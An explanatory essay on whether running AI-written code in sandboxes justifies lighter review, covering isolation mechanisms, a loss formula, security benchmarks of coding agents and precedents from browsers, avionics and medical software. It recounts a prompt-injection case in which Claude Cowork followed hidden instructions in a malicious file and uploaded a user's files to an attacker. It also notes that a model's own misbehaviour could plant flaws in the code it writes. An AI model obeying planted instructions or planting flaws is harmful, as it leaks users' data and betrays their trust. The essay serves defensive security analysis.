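# Whether sandboxing deployed software justifies lighter review of AI-written code

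## The question and the terms it needs

Sandboxing means running software inside a mechanism that limits what it can read, write, call or contact. Web browsers, phones and cloud services depend on it to run code that their operators cannot fully check. Teams that ship code written by language models now often cite sandboxing as a reason to review that code lightly or not at all. Someone then has to decide whether to accept that argument for a particular piece of software.

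One such request might come from a team at a company whose customers upload spreadsheets and text documents, which a small service converts to PDF. A language model wrote nearly all of the converter. It passes its tests, but nobody on the team has read the code. The team wants to release it because it runs in a container. A container is a packaged program that has its own private view of files and the network but shares an operating system with other programs.

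The converter is a *component*, meaning a piece of software that can be deployed or called separately, such as a parser, a plug-in or a small app. It is *AI-written* because a model produced most of its code, and it would still be AI-written if a person read every line.

The team's argument follows a respectable line of reasoning. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a survey of ten years of research papers, describes the appeal of sandboxing this way. When a program is too complex for anyone to vet, developers can put it in a sandbox and vet the sandbox, which is simpler. Pydantic, for one, has built a product for this case. According to its *Security Model*, the Monty interpreter exists "to run code that a language model wrote and nobody reviewed".

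The idea has some merit, but it only moves the checking from the component to the sandbox. The survey found that researchers relied too much on ad hoc arguments when they claimed their sandboxes were secure. *A Theory and Tools for Applying Sandboxes Effectively*, a 2016 doctoral thesis, examined how open-source projects used Java's built-in sandbox and found no application that had deployed it successfully for security. Java's sandbox was complicated and easier ones exist, but a team that says its code is sandboxed should still be able to say who checked the sandbox.

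### What review does and what a sandbox does

In *review*, people or tools examine code and its specification for flaws before release. This lowers the chance that a flaw reaches users. It also provides some *assurance*, meaning evidence that the component does what it should and nothing harmful.

A sandbox limits how far damage can spread when something goes wrong, but it doesn't find flaws in the code. A converter that drops the last row of every long table will still drop it inside a sandbox.

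Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions by itself, into the same two parts, how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Containment caps the damage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also says that a tight perimeter lets people relax their oversight, which helps the team's case. But it is referring to a person approving each action while an agent works. Reading code before customers depend on it is a different safeguard, because it can catch a wrong answer that breaks no rule of the sandbox.

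### Privilege, sandbox, boundary, escape

A component's *privilege* is the set of files, data, credentials, network destinations and system calls (requests to the operating system) it may use. WASI is an interface for running WebAssembly programs outside the browser. Its *Security* document explains that a process on Linux or Windows inherits the broad permissions of the user who runs it, unless someone adds further limits. By contrast, a WASI program has no access to anything until the host grants it.

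A *sandbox* is a mechanism that limits what running code can read, write, call or contact; "containment" and "isolation" refer to its effect. The sandboxing survey defines it as an encapsulation mechanism that imposes a security policy on software components. One official US definition, listed in NIST's *Sandbox*, describes an environment that keeps software away from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". Both definitions leave open what the policy allows, so a container holding the password to the customer database is still a sandbox, and an approver learns very little from the word alone.

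The *boundary* is the line that the sandbox enforces, including every channel its designers deliberately left open across it. The converter needs at least two such channels, one for the incoming file and one for the PDF, and will probably also have a storage credential and a logging service. These channels deserve as much attention as the restrictions around them. Pydantic guarantees that code in Monty can reach only what the host gives it, but says it cannot guarantee that what the host gives it is safe. If a developer gives the code a function that fetches any web address, the code has an open network connection even though the sandbox is working as designed.

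An *escape* happens when code inside the sandbox gains an ability that the sandbox exists to deny. Anthropic describes a case in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, where a malicious file in a user's folder carried hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company writes. The upload was not an escape, because the service's address was on the sandbox's permitted list.

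That was *harm inside the boundary*, meaning damage a component can do with the privileges it already has. *Harm outside the boundary* is the further damage possible only after an escape. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, more generally that any setup that allows outgoing network traffic can leak whatever the agent can read, and that any setup that lets it write to the project folder leaves the project's code open to changes.

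### Six kinds of isolation

Most isolation mechanisms differ in how much of the host machine the confined code can touch. The part that matters most is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages files, memory and network for every program and runs with full control of the machine. In roughly rising order of strength:

- A language-level sandbox confines code through the interpreter or runtime that executes it, which simply has no operation for reaching the host except through interfaces the host supplies. Monty works this way, and so does WebAssembly, a portable code format whose designers, in WebAssembly's *Security*, aim to protect users from "buggy or malicious modules". The code shares the runtime with its host, and sometimes the host program's own process.
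- A browser iframe embeds one web page in another, and its sandbox setting takes away the embedded page's scripts, forms and normal identity as part of a website. It shares the browser with the page around it.
- An operating-system process has its own memory, which other programs cannot read or alter without authorisation. It shares the kernel with everything else on the machine and, by default, its user's permissions.
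- A container gives one or more processes a private view of files, processes and network. As Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017), in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, explain, its image should hold only the application's own programs and libraries, and the host's kernel supplies everything else.
- A user-space kernel is a stand-in that runs as an ordinary program and answers the component's system calls itself. The best-known example, gVisor, passes none of those calls straight through, so the component meets the host's kernel only indirectly, through the short list of calls that the stand-in makes on its own account.
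- A virtual machine runs a complete kernel of its own on simulated hardware. It shares the physical machine and the software that manages the simulation, the hypervisor and virtual machine monitor. A microVM is a stripped-down version that starts quickly.

A simple probe shows the difference between the last three. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, checked from inside five sandbox products which kernel each was running on. The container reported the host's own kernel, gVisor a synthetic one, and each of the three microVMs a separate kernel. So if the host's kernel has a flaw that an ordinary program can trigger, that flaw is also there for the converter's code inside a container.

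Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows list the security boundaries it intends to repair when someone breaks them. Virtual machines are on that list, but Windows Server Containers are on a separate list of things people commonly mistake for boundaries. In its container guidance, Microsoft says that neither Windows Server Containers nor Linux containers are a robust boundary for "hostile" shared systems, and that operators of such systems should run each container inside a virtual machine. It considers a shared system hostile if even one workload on it cannot be trusted. A program that nobody has read and that opens files from strangers seems very unlikely to count as trusted.

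The order of the list is only approximate. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) ranks microVMs highest but also rates WebAssembly as strong within a limited scope, well above an ordinary container. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but treats the ranking of some other mechanisms as an open research question that depends on the threat. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware by itself makes a system more or less secure.

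Iframes are particularly hard to classify because their confinement depends on the platform and configuration. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the desktop browser has run most sandboxed iframes in a separate process from the surrounding page since version 127, but on Android this happens only under some conditions. An iframe alone in one of Chromium's low-privilege processes is arguably better confined than an ordinary program with all its user's permissions, but configuration can reverse that. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the HTML standard, defines "allow" keywords that restore abilities the sandbox setting removed, and warns that if one pair of these keywords is given to a page from the same site, the sandbox has no effect.

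All six share two weaknesses. Open network access undoes much of the benefit, because code that cannot get past the kernel can still send out any secret it can read (shayon.dev). None of the six removes side channels, which let code infer other programs' secrets from the behaviour of the processor they share. gVisor leaves side channels to the host's kernel and hardware, and according to the project, virtual machines are in a similar position.

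### Three ways code goes wrong

According to *A Theory and Tools for Applying Sandboxes Effectively*, an unverified component may contain unwanted behaviours, vulnerabilities or malicious code. The same line of the converter's code could be any of these, depending on how it got there and who supplies the files.

An honest bug makes a program misbehave without an attacker. For example, the converter reads a European decimal comma as a thousands separator, and a customer's invoice comes out wrong by a large factor. The sandbox doesn't prevent this because the converter is supposed to write PDFs. Honest bugs can run into the sandbox's limits by accident, for example by filling the disk, but they involve no deliberate attempt to escape.

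Sandboxes are mainly meant to contain exploited bugs, where an attacker searches for an input that triggers the flaw. If the converter mishandles some malformed document, for example, an attacker can upload one to take control of the converter. The attacker then has all the converter's privileges and can try to break out of the sandbox.

A planted flaw is one that someone put in the code deliberately, such as code that copies certain documents elsewhere or waits for a particular file name. Whoever planted it may know what the component is permitted to do and can keep the flaw within those permissions, so it never needs to escape the sandbox. Anthropic traces the security risks of its agents to users, the model's own misbehaviour and outside attackers, any of which could in principle lead to a planted flaw in code that an agent writes.

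The team's argument depends on which of these it has in mind. According to shayon.dev, a container with a system-call filter is probably fine for trusted code "that you wrote and reviewed", because the isolation then guards against accidents. The team proposes to keep the container but drop the review, which is half of that condition.

### The loss formula

A small formula keeps the two safeguards apart. Let f be how often, in a year, a flaw in the component is triggered or exploited. Each time, the component does harm H_in with the privileges it has. With probability e, the chance of escape once a flaw is exploited, the further harm H_out follows. Then:

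Expected yearly loss = f × (H_in + e × H_out)

Multiplied out, the loss is f × H_in + f × e × H_out, and the escape chance e appears only in the second term. Without a sandbox, nothing contains an exploit, so e is one and every exploited flaw can cause a loss of H_in + H_out. Stronger isolation shrinks the second term by lowering e, but even a sandbox that never failed would leave f × H_in unchanged.

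Review acts on f, which multiplies everything. If review cuts f by a fraction r, it is worth

r × f × (H_in + e × H_out)

a year, to set against what the review costs. Compare this with its worth for the same component without a sandbox, r × f × (H_in + H_out). The sandbox has lowered the value of review by r × f × (1 − e) × H_out. That much of the team's argument is correct, and for some components it will be nearly the whole value. But no sandbox can push the value of review below r × f × H_in. If the converter handles public brochures, H_in may be so small that the team is right. If it handles payroll files, a container does nothing about wrong salaries, or about files leaking through a channel the converter is allowed to use.

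All this assumes a fixed set of privileges, which determines which harms fall in which term. Suppose the team cuts off the converter's internet access. The converter could previously send documents to a stranger's server without escaping the sandbox, but now it would have to escape first. That harm moves from H_in to H_out, where e discounts it. This policy change can reduce the converter's expected harm more than replacing its container with a virtual machine while leaving every channel open.

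The same values of f and e will rarely fit all three kinds of failure. For an honest bug, e is close to zero, and almost all the loss comes from H_in. For an exploited bug, e depends on the attacker's skill and the kind of isolation. A planted flaw may be rare, but its author can hide it from reviewers, which lowers r, and may target whatever the component is permitted to access. Calculating the loss for each kind separately and adding the results is safer. Even then, the formula treats r and e as independent, which may not hold if, for instance, the same model wrote both the converter and the configuration of its container.

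## Find out what review would have caught

A team that says review would achieve little is usually claiming that the loss formula has a small f (how often a flaw causes trouble in a year) or a small r (the fraction of that trouble review prevents). The converter's f depends on who uses and attacks it, so no benchmark can supply that number. But researchers have measured how often AI-written code contains flaws and have begun to measure how many of those flaws AI reviewers find.

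### How many flaws the code has

The most useful benchmarks run both functional tests, which check that a program works, and security tests, which attack it. An early example, *BaxBench* (2025), gave 11 models 392 tasks to build the server side of web applications, and even the leading models rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues had coding agents write 186 features from real open-source projects. Human programmers had once written a vulnerable version of each feature. The agent that most often produced working code, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a working feature in 57% of tasks and a feature that was both working and secure in 11.8% of tasks.

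Those models have since been superseded, but Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, keeps testing new ones on an extended version of that benchmark, SusVibes. In spring 2026 the best secure rate in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24%. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% working and 37.4% secure, excluding fixes that the model had apparently memorised. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives a figure more useful to an approver, which is that 57% of the 156 Fable 5.1 solutions that passed every functional test still had the security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did about as badly.

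Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found much the same across a wider range of work. They turned 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 tasks, from filling in one function to rebuilding a whole source tree, and never mentioned security in the instructions. Six agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1%.

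These rates don't apply to code in general. Except for *BaxBench*, the tasks above all come from places where an earlier version had a known vulnerability, so they over-represent code that is easy to get wrong. A function that formats dates will have vulnerabilities less often. The converter is closer to the benchmark tasks because it opens files from strangers. The security tests also check mainly for known flaws, so a program that passes may have others.

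Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 live, public web applications that coding agents had written almost entirely. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, rated two-thirds of them high or critical, and found at least one in 91% of the applications. Even applications with no more than 5,000 lines of code averaged about two each. The study had no comparison group of human-written applications, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. That comparison matters little to an approver, who is deciding whether to release the AI's code.

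Counts of published vulnerabilities look far more reassuring. Researchers at Georgia Tech trace public security advisories back to the code change that introduced each flaw, then check that change for an AI tool's signature (Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*). Among 46,831 advisories between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, they found 78 cases, 43 of them high or critical (Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*). The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March (InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*).

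Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the count of 78 a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, so a team shouldn't read 78 out of 46,831 as a defect rate. His example is OpenClaw, which seems to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 advisories. The researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of those advisories, because most traces of the tools were gone.

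Better models will help, though perhaps unevenly. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families on 380,800 short programs in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*. In every family the newest release wrote secure code more often than the oldest, but no family closed the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was secure. Some of the newest models also made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided.

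Skipping review can also raise the defect rate of later code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Insecure examples lowered the share of secure solutions by 35 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a second experiment with unrelated neighbouring programs, insecure neighbours lowered the share by only about three points compared with having none. If a flaw stays in the converter, an agent may therefore repeat it in the next component it models on the converter.

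### Which flaws a sandbox limits

Wu and colleagues also broke their results down by type of flaw. The percentages below pool all six agents. The last column is a judgement about what an ordinary, well-configured sandbox would do.

| Type of flaw | Working and secure | Effect of a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% | Holds a hijacked component to its own privileges |
| Path and file handling | 24.3% | Blocks files outside the permitted folders |
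| Injection (the program runs input as a command or query) | 23.9% | Confines commands, but not queries to a permitted database |
| Deserialization (the program rebuilds objects from untrusted data) | 19.0% | Holds a hijacked component to its own privileges |
| Access control | 18.3% | None |
| Input validation | 14.6% | Can cap memory and processor use, but lets wrong results through |
| Server-side request forgery (the server contacts an address the attacker chose) | 2.4% | Blocks addresses that the network policy forbids |
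| Information exposure | 0.7% | None when the data leaves in a normal response |

The last two rows cover only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but the pattern is fairly clear. Agents do best where the defence is part of writing careful code, such as checking that an index lies within an array, and worst where it depends on an unwritten policy, such as which data a reply may contain. This is a problem for the team's argument, because sandboxes are good at limiting the memory errors that agents already avoid most often, but can't stop a reply from including another customer's data. In the live applications that Deng and colleagues audited, broken access control, injection and authentication failures made up 60% of the vulnerabilities. A sandbox would not have prevented most of the harm from the access control and authentication failures.

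Some flaws do support the team's argument. In one of the Georgia Tech cases, a PDF tool could expand a small compressed file until the machine ran out of memory. The converter could easily have the same flaw, but a memory limit on its container would reduce the damage to a failed conversion.

The easiest improvement is to ask the model for secure code before any review takes place. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for it, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from about 25% to 46%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, and a fourth barely changed. The added sentence had almost no effect on information exposure or request forgery.

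### How many of the flaws reviewers find

Scores for AI reviewers vary so much between tests that a single score is of little use. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76% on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests finding and patching security bugs. The best model had reached 80% on that test by November. On *SecProbe* (2026), a similar test, GPT-5.6 Sol passes about 25% of the time, and no agent passes 30% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also has the highest score in the published sample of results from Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, at only 35.58.

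Different scoring rules probably explain much of this. *SecProbe* counts a pass only when the repair is complete, and agents' average scores for partial progress ranged from 51 to 76 out of 100. Vercel combines recall, the share of real flaws that the model reports, with precision, the share of its reports that are real, so false alarms lower the score. An approver whose team relies on an AI reviewer should ask for separate recall and precision figures, measured on code like the component's.

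Agents can often recognise their own mistakes when asked to review their code. Sun and colleagues had agents review code to which the same agents had just added a vulnerability, and the agents identified it 69.9% of the time. All of that code was vulnerable, so the test didn't measure how often agents raise false alarms. A different model may catch vulnerabilities that the first one misses, since the six agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark secured partly different tasks, but models can also miss the same ones.

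The audit by Deng and colleagues is the strongest evidence here for AI review, though it also needed human experts to check the findings. They ran four AI audits on each application, which produced 11,150 raw reports and, after merging, 2,125 distinct candidates. A validation agent and then two human experts rejected almost half of the candidates. On a practice application with known vulnerabilities, the AI audits found 95.7% of them. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the live applications without seeing the results, and the audit had already found everything they reported.

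Traditional static analysis, in which a tool checks code against known insecure patterns without running it, is a weaker substitute. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an older test on code by GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people inspecting the same code found it in 74%. Those people had built the benchmark and knew which weakness to look for in each sample, so an ordinary reviewer would probably score well below 74%.

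For ordinary reviewers, local data will be more useful than any published average. A team can plant a few known flaws in components due for review and count how many its reviewers report. This gives a rough value of r for its own reviewers at their usual pace.

### If people only skim

Supporters of lighter review can reasonably reply that human reading has become a formality, because people can't read code as fast as agents write it. Sun and colleagues cite Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code, and a 2026 survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily. Yet *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a third of security leaders still rely on manual review before launch.

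*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google that had a change too large for any reviewer to grasp. Related changes got stuck waiting for reviewers in other time zones, and by the end of the week the main version of the software was broken. Colleagues facing a constant stream of small requests began to click "Approve" by reflex. The team now approves some changes on condition that the tests pass, which removes 12-hour delays, and attaches an AI-written summary of the risks to each one.

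Developers were approving code without careful review before coding agents existed. In *Party of One for Code Review!*, Beck recalls that proposed changes sat for days before AI was in use, and admits approving some without really understanding them. The maker of an AI review tool sponsored that essay. Both accounts are personal, and neither includes a count of the changes that were merged unread.

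If r is close to zero, skipping review loses almost nothing. But that would be equally true without a sandbox, so it can't support the claim that the sandbox makes review unnecessary. This reasoning also depends on a skim and no review being the only options, when a person could instead check the findings of an AI audit or spend half an hour reading the code carefully.

Haynes estimates that at $100 an hour, spending half an hour reading each of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for generating them. Of those solutions, 89 had the flaw. If reviewers caught half of these, an assumption made only for illustration, each flaw found would cost about $175. Ordinary code has fewer flaws, so each would cost more to find, perhaps several times more. That may be too much for public brochures, but it seems cheap for payroll files.

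Even a skim catches some vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues traced 50 vulnerabilities, 90% of them of high or critical severity, to security tasks marked as unfinished in the code. One application signed users in without checking their password, just below a comment about adding the check later. Anyone skimming that file would probably have noticed the missing check.

### What the word "review" covers

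A team that asks for "lighter review" usually doesn't say which part it wants to drop. Review combines several jobs, and a sandbox can take over some of the work in only two: reading the code and tracing its dependencies.

A sandbox can replace some of the code review that would catch exploitable bugs, but not the review that would catch a misplaced decimal in a customer's invoice.

Tracing dependencies means finding out which outside libraries a component uses and whether they are current and trustworthy. Deng and colleagues found supply-chain flaws in 28% of their applications. A sandbox helps by confining a bad library to the component's privileges, but the team still needs the list of libraries to know when one needs an urgent update.

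Someone also has to check the specification, because code can follow a bad specification exactly. In one application that Deng and colleagues studied, the agent followed the project's written guide and protected a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts letters along the alphabet. This exposed the key. Another 15% of the vulnerabilities came from design choices that put a convincing demonstration ahead of security. The sandbox's policy is based on the same decisions about what the component should do, so it can't correct them.

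Tests and static analysis take little effort, so they are worth keeping in any case, but passing them proves less than teams tend to assume. Haynes describes a flaw in a compiler, which stored the length of an array before copying the data into it. Swapping two lines of the repaired code would bring the flaw back, and every functional test would still pass.

People can also learn how the code works by reviewing it. Beck lists shared knowledge among review's traditional purposes and adds a newer one, keeping the code simple enough for both people and AI tools to change safely. If the converter starts rejecting valid files on payday, running it in a container won't help anyone work out why.

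### A parser whose developer rarely reads the code

The best example of doing without human code review doesn't depend on a sandbox. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a parser that splits Bash and PowerShell commands into their parts. Netclaw, an AI assistant, uses it to decide which commands match patterns the user has already approved. If the parser misparses a command, Netclaw may run something the user never allowed. Thousands of installations depend on the parser, and Stannard rarely reviews its code.

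Stannard thinks three properties make this possible. The parser has a narrow job. It reports how a command is structured, without judging whether the command is safe, and stops with a warning when a command is too complex to analyse. It is also quick to verify, because thousands of commands with known correct results run through it in under a minute, and the whole collection runs again after every change. And because Stannard also develops Netclaw, he sees failures quickly and adds them to the collection.

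He still does a good deal of checking, but in effect he has moved his effort from the code to the specification and the tests. He works on the specification, gathers examples and counter-examples from Netclaw's logs, makes sure that other developers could use the parser's output, and watches for commands that Netclaw should have recognised but didn't. One weakness is that commands from ordinary use may not include the ones an attacker would construct to fool the parser. Regressions still occur, and some errors are found only when Netclaw handles a command wrongly.

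Stannard treats the parser as an exception. He says people should read most AI-written code, and that the three properties don't apply to the vast majority of software projects. Applications for end users handle personal data, secrets and connections to other systems, which take a lot of work to verify.

The converter is an intermediate case. Its job is narrow, and the team could build a large collection of documents with known correct PDFs. But checking that a page looks right is harder than comparing a parser's output, and customers may not notice a missing row for weeks. The converter also handles customers' files and probably holds a storage credential. If the team built that collection, included hostile files, and had a quick way to hear about bad conversions, it could make a serious case for reading less of the code, though the container would add very little to that case.

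## Compare the rules that already let isolation lower a requirement

The converter's team can also point to precedent. Browser developers and the makers of aircraft and medical devices already accept less assurance for some software because it is isolated from the rest of the system, and the rules for handling payment cards allow this too. Each concession has conditions, which an approver can compare with what the team is offering.

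### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium is the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may combine at most two of the following:

- untrustworthy input, which comes from a source the browser can't authenticate or has a format that is hard to parse;
- an unsafe language, mainly C or C++, in which a small mistake can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory and take it over;
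- high privilege, such as that of the main browser process, which can do anything its user can.

Chromium's security team will generally refuse a change that processes untrusted input in a memory-unsafe language outside a sandbox. The developer then has to remove one of those three conditions by proving that the input comes from a trusted source, rewriting the code in a memory-safe language, or moving it into a sandbox.

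PNG images are the project's own example of the sandbox option. The format is complicated, and its C decoder has had memory errors in the past. Chromium handles an image from an unknown website in these steps:

1. A sandboxed process with few privileges receives the PNG and runs the decoder.
2. The decoder turns the PNG into a bitmap, which is just a block of raw pixels, its size and a few facts about how to read it.
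3. The sandboxed process sends the bitmap to a more privileged process in a structured message.
4. The privileged process reads only that message, and rejects it if it is malformed.

A malicious PNG may still take over the decoder. The attacker would then control the contents of the message, but would need a second bug in the much smaller code that reads it. Chromium accepts this risk because the bitmap code is simple and developers can easily fuzz the message reader (test it with huge numbers of malformed inputs). The project keeps a short list of types it considers safe to pass this way, which includes the bitmap in only one pixel format. A value that arrives safely can still be malicious, and Chromium gives the example of a file path that points outside its folder.

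The rule relaxes the choice of language by letting a developer use C++ to process hostile input inside the sandbox. It doesn't waive code review, and in one case it adds some. Rust is a memory-safe language with an "unsafe" mode that switches off some of the protection, and Chromium requires an expert to review any code that uses this mode. The requirement applies even inside a sandbox, because code in a memory-safe language must be fit for high privilege to be allowed anywhere in Chromium.

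The rule is of little use to the converter's team. A pure Python converter satisfies it without a container, even if it drops rows from tables, because the rule is mainly about memory errors. If the converter calls a C library to decode embedded pictures, it probably counts as unsafe code, since Chromium treats a safe-language wrapper around C++ as unsafe. It would then need to run with low privilege, and a container holding a credential for every customer's files hardly counts as low privilege.

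Chromium admits that some of its existing code breaks the rule. For example, its networking process on Windows is written in C++, handles plenty of untrustworthy data and doesn't run in a sandbox by default. Such code persists partly because extra processes use a lot of resources. Chromium explains in a separate account of its memory-safety work that this is especially a problem on Android, where extra processes cause the phone to shut down background apps more often. The rule has even stopped developers from shipping features, because a new process for the untrustworthy data would have used too many resources.

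According to the same account, about 70% of the browser's serious security bugs were memory errors, based on 912 bugs since 2015. Chromium, which has long experience with sandboxing, concluded that it was reaching the limits of that approach, and that removing bugs at their source was the way to stay ahead of attackers that took the least effort. It still considers sandboxes necessary, but it decided to put more effort into the code inside them.

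### Firefox's RLBox

Firefox uses dozens of outside libraries, nearly all written in C, to decode images, fonts, audio and video. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes RLBox, a framework that puts each library in its own small sandbox. The browser's developers then no longer have to trust or even understand the library's internals.

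In the version that Firefox ships, developers compile the library to WebAssembly, so it can access only the memory set aside for it. RLBox marks everything the library returns as "tainted". Firefox code may store a tainted value or do arithmetic with it. Before the code can use the value in a way that could affect the browser itself, such as to choose what to do next, a developer must write a function that checks the value. Otherwise, the program won't compile.

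A JPEG decoder reports which row of the image it has reached, and Firefox uses that number to calculate where the next row of pixels belongs in memory. A hijacked decoder could report a row outside the image, so the developer writes a check, called a validator, to confirm that the row is within it.

Narayan and colleagues tested an earlier prototype, with six libraries sandboxed, on 11 websites. When they confined the libraries with checks inserted into the compiled code, pages took 3% longer to load and peak memory use rose by 25%. When they used separate operating-system processes instead, pages took 13% longer and peak memory use rose by 18%. The first sandboxed library to ship, a font shaper called Graphite, ran 85% slower in its WebAssembly sandbox, but users couldn't notice because fonts account for so little of a page's loading time. According to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again*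 (2021), RLBox reached all of Firefox's supported platforms with version 95.

The work for developers was also modest. Sandboxing a library took a little over two days on average and added about 180 lines of code. RLBox found 100 places where Firefox had to check a value, and 35 different validators of a few lines each covered them all. Narayan and colleagues still found writing the validators the hardest part, because it requires knowing which values make sense. RLBox can't check whether a validator is right, and its security guarantees hold only if all of them are. The researchers made many mistakes at this interface themselves before they had the tool to catch them, and they warn that such mistakes can nullify a sandbox.

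RLBox also has a function that removes the taint without any check. It has legitimate uses, such as passing on raw pixels, but anyone reviewing code that uses RLBox should search for calls to it.

The researchers were selective about what they sandboxed. Decoders suit the method because they need hardly any privilege, and someone who takes over an image decoder can at worst change how images look. The researchers saw little point in sandboxing the browser's JavaScript engine this way, since an attacker who controls the engine already controls the web application. They also avoided putting several libraries in one sandbox, because an attacker who breaks into the weakest library gains the powers of the most capable one. The converter should therefore have its own container.

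### Partitions in aircraft computers

In older airliners, each flight function, such as the autopilot or flight management, had its own computer. A fault in one function rarely spread because the functions shared so little. Newer designs run several functions on one computer to save weight, power and money, and rely on *partitioning*, a combination of hardware and software that keeps the functions apart. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for the US aviation regulator and NASA, examines what partitioning must achieve.

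DO-178C, the current certification guidelines for airborne software, assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect of its failure. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. Level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects, and the guidelines set no objective for reviewing its source code. This is close to the exemption that the converter's team wants.

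Without partitioning, a Level D function can't share a computer with a Level A function and stay at Level D, because its faults could spread. Rushby cites the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. Partitioning lets engineers assess each function by the effects of its own failure. This can save money. It can also improve safety, because designers have a reason to leave out useful extras such as continuous self-testing if everything in an autopilot has to meet Level A.

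In return, DO-178C requires software that provides partitioning to meet the highest level of any function it separates. If a Level D function shares a computer with a Level A autopilot, the partitioning software must be Level A. Rushby likewise argues that partitioning is at least as critical as the most critical function it supports.

Rushby also proposes what he calls a gold standard for how well the separation should work. Partitions on a shared computer should contain faults as well as if each had its own processor and devices, with dedicated lines for any communication between them. This has two parts:

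- *Spatial partitioning* stops software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, or from commanding its devices.
- *Temporal partitioning* stops it from affecting the service that another partition gets from shared resources, including how quickly and regularly that service arrives.

Teams that describe their sandbox usually cover spatial isolation. But the converter's container may protect other programs' files and still let one enormous spreadsheet severely slow those programs, unless someone has limited the container's processor time and memory.

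The size of the barrier also matters, because all of it has to meet the highest level. In Rushby's comparison, partitions on top of a full operating system depend on a great deal of that system's software for their separation. Partitions on a minimal kernel, each with its own copy of most other services, depend only on that kernel and the hardware. An ordinary container is closer to the first design, because its barrier includes the host's entire kernel.

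Conforming to a standard interface doesn't prove that a barrier works. ARINC 653 defines how flight software interacts with a partitioned operating system, and Rapita Systems quotes the standard's warning that compliance must not be taken to assure "robust partitioning". An approver could likewise treat "it runs in a container" as a description of the design that still needs evidence that the barrier works.

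Engineers may want partitions even where they don't lower any requirement. Rushby recommends them between functions that have all met the same assurance level, because it is much harder to show that software has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job. Partitions can contain unintended effects that even thorough assurance misses.

### Segregated software in medical devices

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the international standard usually known as IEC 62304, also requires more work when the possible harm is greater. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), a guide by European test bodies and manufacturers, explains the three classes in the standard's first edition. Software is Class C if it could lead to serious injury, Class B if it could lead only to lesser injury, and Class A if it could lead to none. Manufacturers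 must document the architecture of Class B and C software, but only Class C software needs a documented detailed design. Class A software still requires a minimum set of activities.

Each part of a system inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer documents why that part can't contribute to equally serious harm. To give a part a lower class, the manufacturer must also segregate it, according to StarFish Medical's *Class C Firmware for Medical Devices*. Segregation means keeping parts from influencing each other in unintended ways. The standard requires manufacturers to state how they ensure that segregation works, and the Johner Institute adds that they must demonstrate this whenever parts of one system have different classes.

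The standard doesn't prescribe a method of isolation. The Johner Institute considers a separate processor and memory area usually sufficient. Team-NB accepts even separate operating-system processes in most cases, but it expects tests to show that the less critical part can't alter safety-related data or software, delay a safety function or corrupt anything the two parts share, such as processor registers. It suggests putting shared resources under stress and checking that the critical parts keep working.

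In the first edition, the class depended only on how severe the harm could be. Manufacturers had to assume that the software would fail, which meant ignoring f in the loss formula, so a good test record couldn't lower the class. A 2015 amendment introduced a more risk-based classification, so the older guide isn't a reliable source for the current details.

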